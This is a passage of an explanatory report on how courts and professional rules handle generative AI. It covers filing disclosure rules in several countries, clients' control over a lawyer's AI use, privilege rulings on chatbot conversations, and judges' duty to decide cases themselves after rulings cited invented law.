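Singapore's guide for court users does not require a declaration on filing, but a court may ask a party to declare that they have followed the guide.

### The American path

Courts in the United States began by requiring certificates. On 30 May 2023, days after the invented citations in *Mata* made the news, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas ordered everyone who appeared before him, with or without a lawyer, to file a certificate at the outset. The certificate had to state either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check anything the AI drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr would strike out the filings of any lawyer who did not file the certificate.

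Starr's order handled missing declarations better than most later rules. It required everyone to file a certificate, so a clerk could see at once when one was missing. When a rule applies only to people who use AI, a brief without a declaration may come from someone who used none or from someone who hid it.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for briefs filed there. Filers would have had to confirm either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed the generated text, citations and legal analysis for accuracy. The court dropped the plan in June 2024 after a public consultation and reminded lawyers that their existing duties applied.

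The Northern District of Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, took the opposite approach three months later. Its local rule requires parties who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The judge may then order them to identify the generated parts. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania issued an order that combines nearly all the approaches. A party must disclose the use of generative AI, identify the generated portions, name the tool and explain how they used it. The party must also certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate. Breaching the order can lead to a fine or a referral to the state bar.

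A national disclosure rule looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that federal officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rulemaking project. It lists concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even a successful project might not have covered briefs. The judiciary's best-known AI proposal, draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, concerns machine-generated evidence at trial and would not have required anyone to disclose how they drafted a filing. Lawyers who work in several federal courts therefore still have to look up each court's rule and often each judge's order.

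### One brief under seven rules

Suppose the bakery owner's lawyer writes a brief using an AI search tool to find the cases, a grammar tool with AI built in to tidy the sentences, and a chatbot to write two paragraphs on how the owner bought the oven. The table shows how each rule, as worded, would apply. Courts have not settled several of these points.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the lawyer must provide |
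|---|---|---|
| Indian draft | All three | A certificate on filing, plus central verification of the two paragraphs |
| Federal Court of Canada | The two paragraphs | A declaration at the start that identifies them |
| New South Wales practice note | The two paragraphs are enough | A statement that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant |
| Xiamen guidelines | The two paragraphs, and probably the search | The generated passages, tools, settings, prompts and checks |
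| Northern District of Texas | The two paragraphs; the other tools if they count as generative AI used to prepare the brief | A notice on the first page, and the generated parts if the judge asks |
| Judge Arteaga's order | The same as in Texas | The generated parts, the tool, how the lawyer used it, and a certificate for every citation |
| Civil Justice Council proposals | None | The name of the responsible lawyer |

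Now suppose the two generated paragraphs are correct, but the search tool misdescribed a precedent and the lawyer relied on the description. The Canadian declaration would direct the judge to the correct paragraphs instead of the mistake. The Indian certificate would disclose that AI was used, but the judge would have to ask where. The New South Wales statement and Judge Arteaga's certificate cover all citations, including those the lawyer found without AI, so a lawyer who does the check properly would catch the mistake before it reaches the court.

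The result changes if the owner also uses the same grammar tool on their witness statement. Correcting the spelling should cause no difficulty under the English proposals. But if the tool changes "about a month" to "within a month", an edit a busy person could easily accept with one click, it has influenced the substance, and the owner can no longer truthfully sign the declaration.

### How few people declare

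The best evidence on compliance comes from the Federal Court of Canada, where compliance is poor. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton counted only "three or four" declarations of AI use in almost 28,000 filings in 2024. If even 1% of those filings had contained AI-generated text, about 280 should have included a declaration.

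Nobody knows what share of filings contain AI-generated text. In Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, Crampton says more than half the room raise their hands when someone at a legal conference asks who uses AI. This is weak evidence about filings, because attendees may be unusually keen on technology, and many may use AI for emails or research without putting its text in a court document. Even so, it is hard to believe that only four filings in a year contained AI-generated text.

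Some lawyers had probably never read the notice. Others may have feared that a declaration would count against them. The court tried to remove that fear in May 2024 by promising that its judges would draw no negative inferences from a declaration. According to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, compliance still remained "almost non-existent", and the judges also made their appeal on YouTube. Some lawyers may also omit the declaration because they have reworked a generated draft and regard it as their own.

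For the first year and a half, failing to declare AI use also carried little penalty. In June 2025 the court warned in its practice guidelines that ignoring the notice could lead to consequences including an order to pay costs, as Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* explains. The 2024 count predates this warning, so it cannot show whether the threat of costs works. Enforcement is also difficult because a court usually discovers undeclared AI use only when the filing contains an obvious error, so a lawyer who checks the work well can leave it undeclared with little risk.

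### The objections

India's Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, wants the court to drop regulations 43(3) and 43(4). As Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, the association argues that advocates are already personally responsible for the accuracy of every filing, so a separate duty to disclose AI use adds nothing.

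Disclosure can also help before anyone has found an error, which that argument leaves out. In Mach (2026), *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, Canadian judges describe filings that are cleaner and longer than before but require more verification. Judges used to take bad spelling and muddled arguments as a sign to read carefully, and a declaration of AI use could replace some of that warning. It would help most with self-represented litigants, who have no professional duties for a judge to rely on. The benefit is smaller with lawyers, because a judge should be able to trust their citations whether or not they used AI.

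The association also calls routine disclosure impractical, which is a strong objection to the Indian wording. If nearly every brief carries a declaration, judges will stop reading them. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council expects that it will soon be difficult to tell when someone has used AI, because legal software increasingly includes it. The Council adds that a declaration might lead to more questions and delay. Canada's rule is narrower, but Sookman (2023) made a similar complaint in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, that the original version was too broad.

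Careful drafting solves part of this problem. The council would exempt what it calls administrative uses, such as spelling and grammar correction, transcription, formatting and accessibility software. Legal research tools are harder to classify, and the council's working group disagreed about them. Exempting them keeps the rule simple, but then it wouldn't cover the tool that caused the error in the oven brief. This objection probably defeats a duty to disclose any use of AI, though a duty limited to generated text or AI-influenced evidence can survive it.

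American lawyers also worry that disclosure could expose work product, the material a lawyer prepares for a case, which US law largely protects from the other side. If the owner's lawyer asked a chatbot how to answer the charge that the bakery never cleaned the oven, the supplier could learn a lot from the prompt. This is a serious objection to the Xiamen guidelines, and it could apply to regulation 43(4) if a judge asked for too much. It hardly applies to the Canadian declaration, which reveals only that AI wrote certain paragraphs. A judge who needs to know more could examine the prompts privately.

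The Civil Justice Council also decided against a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The council had warned in its interim report that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

The association's remaining concern is that disclosure could prejudice a litigant or influence the judge. The Canadian figures make this more plausible. If only four people in a year declare AI use, they stand out, while everyone else appears not to have used it. The court's promise not to draw negative inferences binds only its judges, so an opponent can still use a declaration against the litigant. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the rule is meant to make opponents look harder at AI text. That is a fair reply if most AI users declare, but when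 almost none do, the extra scrutiny falls on the few who followed the rule.

The association proposes to avoid this with a certificate that everyone has to sign. Lawyers who ask India's Supreme Court to hear an appeal already file a certificate with the petition, and the association would add a statement that the lawyer has personally verified every citation, precedent and statute. No one would have to define AI or reveal a prompt, and honest users would not stand out. The court would no longer learn who used AI, but it can find out whether a case exists without knowing that. This seems the better rule for legal argument, but it does not suit evidence, where the court and the other side need to know whether the words are the witness's own.

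A lawyer who would file a document without checking it may also sign such a certificate without checking. The signature would do little to prevent a false assurance, but would make it easier to prove.

It would also be a hard promise for a self-represented litigant with no access to a paid legal database. The Civil Justice Council's interim report suggested that a declaration of AI use from such litigants might at least alert the court, though they might ignore the requirement. The final report left these litigants for urgent separate work. For now, under guidance from October 2025, an English judge who sees a self-represented litigant's document that looks like the work of a chatbot may ask about it, find out what checks the litigant made and explain that the litigant is responsible for it. This works only if the judge notices the signs of AI use, which is less likely when filings are cleaner.

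## A client's say over a lawyer's use of AI

A lawyer can meet every duty to the court without the client knowing that AI was used. A bakery owner, for example, might want to keep the business's accounts out of a chatbot, have a person write the statement of claim, or pay less because software wrote the first draft. American conduct rules give clients the most control over their confidential information and much less over who or what does the work.

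*Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, by Browning and Brescia, reprints the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 and opinions from Florida, Texas and New York City. All of these opinions are advisory.

### Putting the client's facts into a tool

Lawyers must keep confidential all information relating to a client's case, whatever its source, unless the client gives informed consent or an exception applies. Opinion 512 focuses mainly on "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users type and may reproduce it later. If the owner's lawyer enters the bakery's weekly takings into one, a colleague at the same firm who acts for a rival bakery could later receive that figure in an answer without knowing where it came from, so the risk exists even if only one firm uses the tool.

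A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into a self-learning tool. The lawyer must explain why they want to use the tool, what kinds of information would go into it, how others might use that information against the client, and how the client would benefit. A general clause in the engagement letter (the contract between lawyer and client) saying that the firm may use AI is not enough, because it doesn't tell the client which facts will leave the office or who might see them. The letter can still record a proper explanation and any instructions from the client.

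The opinion is less clear about whether lawyers need a client's consent to use tools that do not learn from their users. Its section on confidentiality requires consent only for self-learning tools, but its section on communication refers back to that rule without repeating the limit. Read literally, the communication section would require consent for almost any use of AI on a client's file. The limit probably still applies, because that section is presented only as a restatement of the confidentiality rule.

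Local bar opinions also differ on when a lawyer needs a client's consent. The New York City Bar requires no consent if a secure system keeps the information within the firm's own databases, or if the lawyer removes the confidential details first. Florida recommends consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to any outside AI program. In Texas, a lawyer needs the client's consent unless reasonably satisfied that the tool will protect the information, and even then should at least consider discussing the risks. Opinion 512 notes that its conclusion was based on the tools of July 2024. Lawyers will need to ask for consent less often if their firms move to products that do not learn from client data.

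### AI in the work itself

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer must disclose the use of AI if the client asks or if their agreement requires it. The lawyer must also disclose it without being asked when AI output will influence a significant decision. If the supplier offers to refund 60% of the oven's price, and the lawyer recommends accepting because an AI system predicts defeat at trial, the owner is entitled to know about the prediction. The same may apply if the client chose the lawyer for a particular skill and would not expect the lawyer to use AI in its place. But a lawyer who uses AI to draft a routine letter, without giving it confidential facts, may never have to mention it.

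The New York City opinion suggests that lawyers consider telling clients about AI uses that people do not generally regard as routine. Under that test, the more common a use becomes, the less reason a lawyer has to mention it, even to a client who would object. Clients can best protect themselves by asking, but many will not think to. Curtis argues in *AI is more efficient but can harm lawyer-client trust* that clients rarely learn how much of the work done for them involved AI and so cannot compare services. This is a New Zealand opinion piece that is not based on a survey, but the claim is plausible because a finished letter looks much the same whether or not the lawyer used AI.

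### The bill

A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for hours worked. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and a document would take six hours to write without AI. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes entering the information and two hours checking and correcting the draft, so the client should pay $675 instead of $1,800. The lawyer may charge for checking, so the client saves less when a document contains many citations.

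Fixed fees are harder to judge. Opinion 512 says only that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable when AI makes the work much faster. The Florida opinion encourages lawyers to consider fixed or contingent fees so that both lawyer and client benefit from the efficiency.

A lawyer can usually pass on the actual cost of a pay-per-use AI service that reviews thousands of contracts for one client, but a grammar tool in a word processor is normally part of the firm's overheads. In Florida, a lawyer who cannot work out what a subscription cost for a particular case may not divide the monthly charge among clients. Lawyers may not charge for learning to use a tool they will use regularly, but they may agree on a charge for learning an unfamiliar tool if the client asks for it. They must explain all such charges to the client beforehand.

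### Italy's duty to inform

Italian law requires lawyers to inform clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. This duty comes from Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which covers the "intellectual professions", including lawyers. The article also restricts their use of AI to instrumental and supporting tasks and requires human intellectual work to predominate.

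This duty is broader than the American one because it applies even when the client has not asked and no significant decision is involved. However, the article does not mention consent or set a penalty. An Italian bakery owner should therefore be told about the AI, but article 13 gives the owner no veto. Other rules on confidentiality still apply. The first part of the article also limits what a client can accept, with no exception for someone who would happily let AI do most of the work for a lower fee.

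Professional bodies and publishers have responded with standard forms. A note to the model notice for lawyers from the legal journal La Nuova Procedura Civile (2025) argues that a firm need not name its AI tool, because the law does not expressly require it, the choice of tool is part of the firm's know-how, and nobody expects lawyers to list the journals and databases they consult. The note also argues that the word "exhaustive" describes only the language of the notice.

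The comparison with journals is weak because a journal does not receive the client's facts. Language that omits the tool's name, the most useful piece of information, also hardly seems exhaustive. Without the name, the bakery owner cannot look up what the tool's supplier does with the data.

Other professions have taken a similar approach. The notice in Ordine degli Psicologi del Piemonte's *Informativa sull’utilizzo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale (IA)* (2026), from a regional psychologists' body, tells clients that the practice "may" use AI for tasks such as summaries and drafts. According to Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell’Intelligenza Artificiale*, the national accountants' council has published a model clause for engagement letters. Such a clause might satisfy article 13, which only requires informing clients, but fail Opinion 512 if a lawyer relied on it as consent. If every professional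 hands out the same notice, clients will learn very little from it about their own case.

### Clients with and without bargaining power

A large company can set rules for AI use in its outside counsel guidelines, the standing instructions it gives to law firms. It could forbid firms to enter its data into certain tools, require approval before each use, or insist on AI for document review and refuse to pay for the slower method. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to disclose their AI use if these guidelines call for it. The company can also check the bills and send its next case to another firm.

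Legal-aid clients have the same formal protections. The New York City opinion expressly applies to legal assistance organisations, so a tenant facing eviction has the same right to confidentiality as any other client. But if the tenant refuses AI and the office will not work without it, there may be no other lawyer to turn to. The tenant's consent could then be fully informed but hardly free. A defendant with a court-appointed lawyer is in a similar position. Farris, for example, had not hired the lawyer whose AI-assisted briefs led the Sixth Circuit to delay his appeal.

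If AI lets a legal-aid office take on more cases, a client who insists on slower work without it uses time that the office could have spent on someone else. That is a fair reason to deny clients a veto over all AI use, but a poor reason to send their confidential facts to an outside company. The office can often respect an objection to data sharing by removing identifying details or using a secure internal system, and still keep most of the time saved.

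### Paying more for work without AI

Clients who want their lawyer to avoid AI should specify which uses they object to. The New York City opinion notes that Microsoft Word, Westlaw, Lexis and internet search engines already include generative AI, and advises lawyers to discuss a request for no AI before agreeing to it. A lawyer could more easily keep a narrower promise to enter no confidential facts into outside tools and to file no text written by AI.

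Opinion 512 does not stop clients from buying work done without AI, though it gives them no right to it. Under the association's model rules, the client sets the goals of the case and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. The official comment on those rules says that lawyers usually defer to clients on expense. In the earlier example, the owner could therefore choose to pay $1,125 more for a document written without AI. The lawyer may charge for the extra hours actually worked, but should explain the difference in cost first.

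The Texas opinion warns lawyers not to retreat unnecessarily from technology that could save clients significant time and money. That warning protects clients from lawyers who are reluctant to use new tools, so it is a much weaker reason to call the higher fee unreasonable when an informed client has chosen the slower, more expensive method.

A lawyer in private practice may generally decline work that a client wants done without AI. Once the lawyer has agreed to those terms, using AI without the client's permission would break the agreement. If they later disagree, the client can dismiss the lawyer. The lawyer can withdraw in some circumstances, including a fundamental disagreement, but may need the court's permission once a case is under way. Court-appointed lawyers have less freedom to decline, because they need good cause to avoid an appointment.

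Sometimes a lawyer would have to turn down a client who wants no AI used. If the other side hands over a million documents a month before trial, a small firm may be unable to review them competently without software. Opinion 512 says it is conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI for certain tasks. A client who instead wants a cheap AI draft with no human review cannot release the lawyer from the duty to verify what goes to court.

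### The client's own chatbot

Clients can also put their own confidentiality at risk. When a client communicates confidentially with a lawyer to get legal advice, attorney-client privilege lets the client withhold those communications from the other side and the court. In February 2026, two American federal judges considered whether the law protects what a litigant types into a chatbot.

*United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) dealt with an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was under investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write roughly 31 documents outlining his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to do so, although he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home.

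Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. In his view, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on users' conversations and disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but concluded that he had not sought it from Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

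Heppner also claimed that the documents were protected work product. Rakoff rejected this because the lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached a different result on work product. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing a company that demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand on 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court. He found the request late and hardly relevant, and said that in any case the civil procedure rules protect material a party prepares for trial, even without a lawyer. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons" and found that Warner had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because a party gives it up only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

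The two cases differ enough for both results to stand, since one concerned documents seized from a criminal defendant who had lawyers and the other a civil request to a woman representing herself. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Rakoff treated sharing information with Claude like sharing it with any other third party and also rejected an earlier civil decision that had protected a party's own preparations.

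National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. This overstates the importance of the privacy terms. Better terms would not make Claude a lawyer, and Rakoff's ruling on work product did not depend on them. Direction from a lawyer might help more. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a professional who assists a lawyer and whose communications can be privileged, but he did not have to decide this.

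In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and ask what it means for a defendant who uses an AI translator. Their objection is a good one, since a client who brings a human interpreter to a meeting with a lawyer can normally keep the privilege. It seems harsh for someone to lose it because they could only afford software.

Later decisions may settle the matter. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in June that a Texas court had found a consultation with ChatGPT privileged in a commercial dispute. Advocate Magazine's *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery* argues that California's privilege statute gives clients a stronger position than federal law, though no appeal court there had squarely decided the point by May. Ryu, in *AI in the Trenches*, reports that the lawyer Bradford Newman expects the split between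 the two federal rulings to end soon.

Until then, the bakery owner's greatest risk is pasting the lawyer's advice into a consumer chatbot to get a simpler explanation. Rakoff wrote that Heppner gave up any privilege in his lawyers' information by entering it into Claude. *Warner* is of limited help to the owner because it concerned work product protection, which is harder to lose than privilege. An AI tool that records the owner's video calls with the lawyer creates a similar risk. The New York City Bar advises lawyers who know a client is making such a recording to warn the client, and requires lawyers to get the client's consent before they record a call themselves.

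Companies can reduce the risk more easily than individuals. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) suggests that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have the lawyers oversee the chatbots' use. The bakery owner has no legal department to arrange this, but can ask the lawyer to choose the tool and give written instructions for using it.

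The rulings also change what a client gains by refusing a lawyer's AI. A client who refuses it for privacy, then uses a free chatbot at home to limit the higher legal bill that results, may expose more information to an AI supplier than the lawyer's tool would have.

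## The judge's duty to decide in person

A client who dislikes how a lawyer uses AI can hire another lawyer. The bakery owner and the supplier cannot choose another judge, so they depend on the judge's duty to both of them to decide the case in person. Under the rule against delegation, people who hold a power because of their office may not let anyone else exercise it. The state chose the judge, not the judge's assistant or software. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Chuck Grassley made the same point about American federal judges in a speech to the Senate, which must approve their appointment.

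The rule has never required judges to do all the work themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock traders in Kansas City. It compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's and held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that he had to consider the evidence and arguments himself. But it accepted that subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence for him. AI can now do much of that sifting, and it is hard to say at what point the sifting determines the outcome of the case.

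### The comparison with law clerks

Many judges have law clerks who research the law and write first drafts, and this practice is the obvious precedent for drafting with AI. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls how South African courts dealt with a complaint about his work as an assistant. In 1999 he was a trainee under Peter Reynolds, a lawyer arbitrating a commercial dispute. Reynolds told Milo his views on the case and how to write the award. Milo wrote the first draft, and Reynolds restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds' itemised bill and asked the courts to review the award.

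The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds. The parties had agreed that he would have an assistant for substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under his direction. The court added that an assistant may never take over the decision, so the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Judges who use AI can be held to the same test, but they may lack two things that helped Reynolds. The parties to a court case have not agreed to any assistance. Reynolds had also formed a view before the draft existed, whereas an AI system can write a complete ruling before the judge has read any of the file. A judge who works that way starts from the system's conclusion and has to find reasons to depart from it.

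Clerks can say which document troubled them and why they discounted it. An AI system will also explain its draft if asked, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe how the system produced the draft.

### Transcripts, summaries and research

Automated transcription takes over less of the judge's role than other uses of AI. The Supreme Court of India's draft allows automated transcripts if a designated officer reviews them and certifies that they are accurate, so the judge does not have to listen to the whole hearing again. But if the oven case depends on the engineer's exact words, the judge should still check the recording.

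The Indian draft treats the recording of evidence as part of adjudication, while the Supreme People's Court in China lists automatic court records under administrative work. The classification matters in India because regulation 8(3) would let a court's AI secretariat certify a purely administrative tool as reliable, and staff would then no longer have to verify its individual outputs. A tool that transcribes testimony should not qualify, because it records evidence.

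Summaries are riskier because judges use them to avoid reading the full material. In September 2026 the Australian judge Michael Lee told the parties in a class action involving McDonald's to look into using AI to make a huge body of information intelligible. As Milo reports, Lee wanted technology to do work that "does not itself require human judgment". Sorting thousands of records by date fits that description, but choosing which facts belong in a two-page summary does not. A summary of the oven case that gives the supplier's complaint about cleaning a full paragraph but leaves out the owner's maintenance log reflects a judgment about the evidence that the judge did not make. The judge can use the summary to find the disputed points, but then has to read what both sides filed on them.

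Regulation 8(3) of the draft would require Indian judges and officials to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the officer responsible for the tool could waive verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing". The draft does not list acceptable reasons or require anyone to show them to the parties. A judge might record that the file was very long and the hearing was the next day, but an unchecked summary is most dangerous in those conditions. Oddly, a court that restricts a tool would also have to record its reasons, because the draft presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly.

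The European Union's AI Act regulates these tools mainly through their suppliers. Point 8 of Annex III classes AI as high-risk if courts are to use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. The supplier of a summary tool may well claim this exemption, but the claim is weak if judges will read the summary in place of the file. The examples of exempt work in recital 61 are much more minor, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff.

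If the tool is high-risk, article 14 requires that it be designed so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. These duties, which start to apply in December 2027, will ensure that a judge can overrule the tool, but not that the judge will consider doing so.

A judge who uses AI for legal research still has to read the authorities. In a separate opinion in *FJL v TGO*, a South African appeal, Judge Ingrid Opperman looked at practice in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States (Wright, 2026). She concluded that courts in those countries generally accept AI for research, summaries, editing and drafting support, as long as the judge verifies the output and remains responsible for the judgment. Her best-known example is Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, who used ChatGPT to summarise an area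 of law and called it "jolly useful". A judge who knows the area can spot a bad summary quickly, but one who is new to it has to do much of the research that the summary was supposed to save.

### Draft rulings and recommended outcomes

China's Opinions encourage AI that helps to generate and review legal documents, but forbid AI from deciding any case in place of the judge, however far technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference. The Opinions also call for systems that warn when a decision departs from the usual standards. A Chinese judge is therefore free to reject an AI draft, but a second system may flag the resulting decision. A busy judge with a supervisor may find it easier to accept the draft.

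The order of work matters more under Brazil's rules. Ferrari and colleagues describe a scheme that resembles the EU's. It bans some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for high-risk ones. Ferrari belonged to the working group on generative AI set up by the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts. Under the council's Resolution 615 of 2025, text that supports a judge's drafting is low-risk if it follows the judge's instructions, especially on the merits, and the judge supervises it and settles the final version. A system that draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. Reynolds' way of working would therefore be low-risk, while a tool that names the winner before the judge has given any instructions is high-risk.

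In Italy, article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. This covers intermediate steps as well as the result, so an Italian judge who adopted an AI system's view that the engineer was unreliable would give up a reserved decision, even if the judge then personally decided that the supplier should pay. The EU's AI Act has no equally direct rule. Recital 61 calls for final decisions to remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals explain a law and do not create duties, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include AI judges.

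The Indian draft is harder to follow. It does not list drafting judgments among the uses of AI, but the list is only illustrative, and a court's AI authority could approve that use in writing. Regulation 4 limits AI to assisting and gives only judicial officers the authority to decide questions of law, fact and justice. Regulation 16 bars AI from replacing humans in decision-making and from predicting the outcome of disputes. Regulation 20 bans risk scores, including those for bail or witness credibility.

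Regulation 20(1)(c) provides that no AI system shall "perform the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a mandatory human in the loop. The better reading is that AI may offer a view on who should win and the judge must evaluate it independently. Read alone, the ban on adjudication without a human in the loop implies that AI may adjudicate with one, but the rest of the clause makes the output advisory and requires independent judicial evaluation, and the draft's definition of a human in the loop leaves the final decision with a person. Even the better reading is hard to reconcile with the ban on predicting outcomes. If the drafters want to prohibit AI adjudication, they could do so in one plain sentence, as China does.

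The waiver in regulation 8(3) causes a further problem. Nobody can relax regulation 20, so a judge would always have to evaluate an AI system's view on the outcome. But the judge could apparently record reasons for not verifying the citations behind that view, and evaluating legal reasoning is of little use without knowing whether the cases are real.

Regulation 40 also gives the officer supervising an AI system full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output, using independent professional judgment. The rule would protect a judge or official who resists a recommendation, but an officer who accepts every recommendation would also appear to comply with it.

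### How invented law got into rulings

On 30 June 2025 the federal court in New Jersey published an opinion by Judge Julien Neals that let a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. Three weeks later the company's lawyer pointed out a series of errors, and the judge withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) explained in a letter that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy that he had communicated only by word of mouth. Staff had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual rounds of review. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion in August reached the same result.

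Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had to withdraw an order of 20 July 2025. In a letter covered by FedScoop, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case file, and that the published order was an early draft that had skipped review. Between them, his order and a second ruling misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

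According to the two judges, their staff had used AI without proper checks, and drafts went out under the judges' names before the judges had finished with them. On this account, neither judge had delegated a decision to AI, but the litigants were hardly better off, because they received what looked like a judge's decision before the judge had completed one.

Neals responded with a written ban on generative AI for research and drafting. The ban cannot keep AI out altogether because, as he acknowledges in his letter, ordinary research tools now include it. His own citation checker also uses AI, so he tells his clerks to verify its work. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft,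 with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Wingate's remedy seems stronger, since an unwritten ban had already failed in New Jersey and nobody can print a case that does not exist, although it does not guarantee that anyone reads the printouts.

Invented law can also reach a judge through the parties. The California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026) concerned a former couple's dispute over a dog. Leslie Munoz and her lawyer relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case that Munoz had found in a Reddit article. A court commissioner refused Joan Torres Campos any time with the dog and told Torres Campos's own lawyer to write up the order. That lawyer cited *Twigg* and a second fictional case in the order, and the commissioner approved it.

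Trial courts often have lawyers draft orders in this way. This form of outside drafting is much older than AI and has the same weakness, because the text arrives finished and looks as if someone has checked it. The cousin later told the appeal court that she had assumed the citations were sound because they appeared in the official record.

Two Indian cases show courts finding false authorities without outside help. In the Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), a trial court had relied on four fake judgments when it dismissed objections to a report on a disputed property. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh realised that AI had generated them and warned trial courts to stay "vigilant", as quoted by Verdictum, but upheld the ruling on the merits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court temporarily barred any use of the report. It declared that basing a decision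 on fake judgments would be misconduct, not a mere error, and called on the government's senior law officers and the Bar Council to respond.

The same two Supreme Court of India judges went further in July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the company tribunal case with six false authorities. Three did not exist, two were real judgments with invented passages, and one combined the wrong case name, a real citation and an invented passage. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited the authorities and that they came from the tribunal's own research. The first appeal tribunal listed all six in its decision without noticing anything wrong.

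*FJL v TGO*, the appeal in which Opperman wrote, concerned a divorced father who wanted to move two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer appointed for a limited time, had ordered that the children stay at their current school while the father pursued an appeal. The judge's ruling contained about a dozen wrong citations and misattributed quotations. It also relied in five paragraphs on *Lubbe v Volkswagon*, a case that does not exist, and wrongly named the mother's lawyer as the source of some of the references.

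All three appeal judges left the children in their school. Wright, writing for himself and one other judge, saw no need to discuss AI because he considered the order correct. Opperman thought AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court if she could have concluded that a machine was the true decision-maker. Without that finding, she decided the question afresh on real law.

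### Whether editing a draft counts as deciding

Suppose the judge in the oven case receives an AI draft in favour of the supplier, spends an hour on it and signs. The number of changes is weak evidence of who decided. The judge may have rewritten every sentence for style without questioning the result, or may have read the whole file, agreed with the draft and changed nothing.

South Africa's Constitutional Court gives a more useful standard in a case that Milo cites, about the inventor of a free call-back service. A court must apply its own reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them. In the oven case, those issues might be whether the oven was faulty when it arrived and whether poor cleaning caused the breakdown. A judge has decided the case if they have read the evidence on both issues and could explain the result without the draft. If they can say only that the draft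 seemed persuasive, they have approved the draft without deciding the case, even if the result is right.

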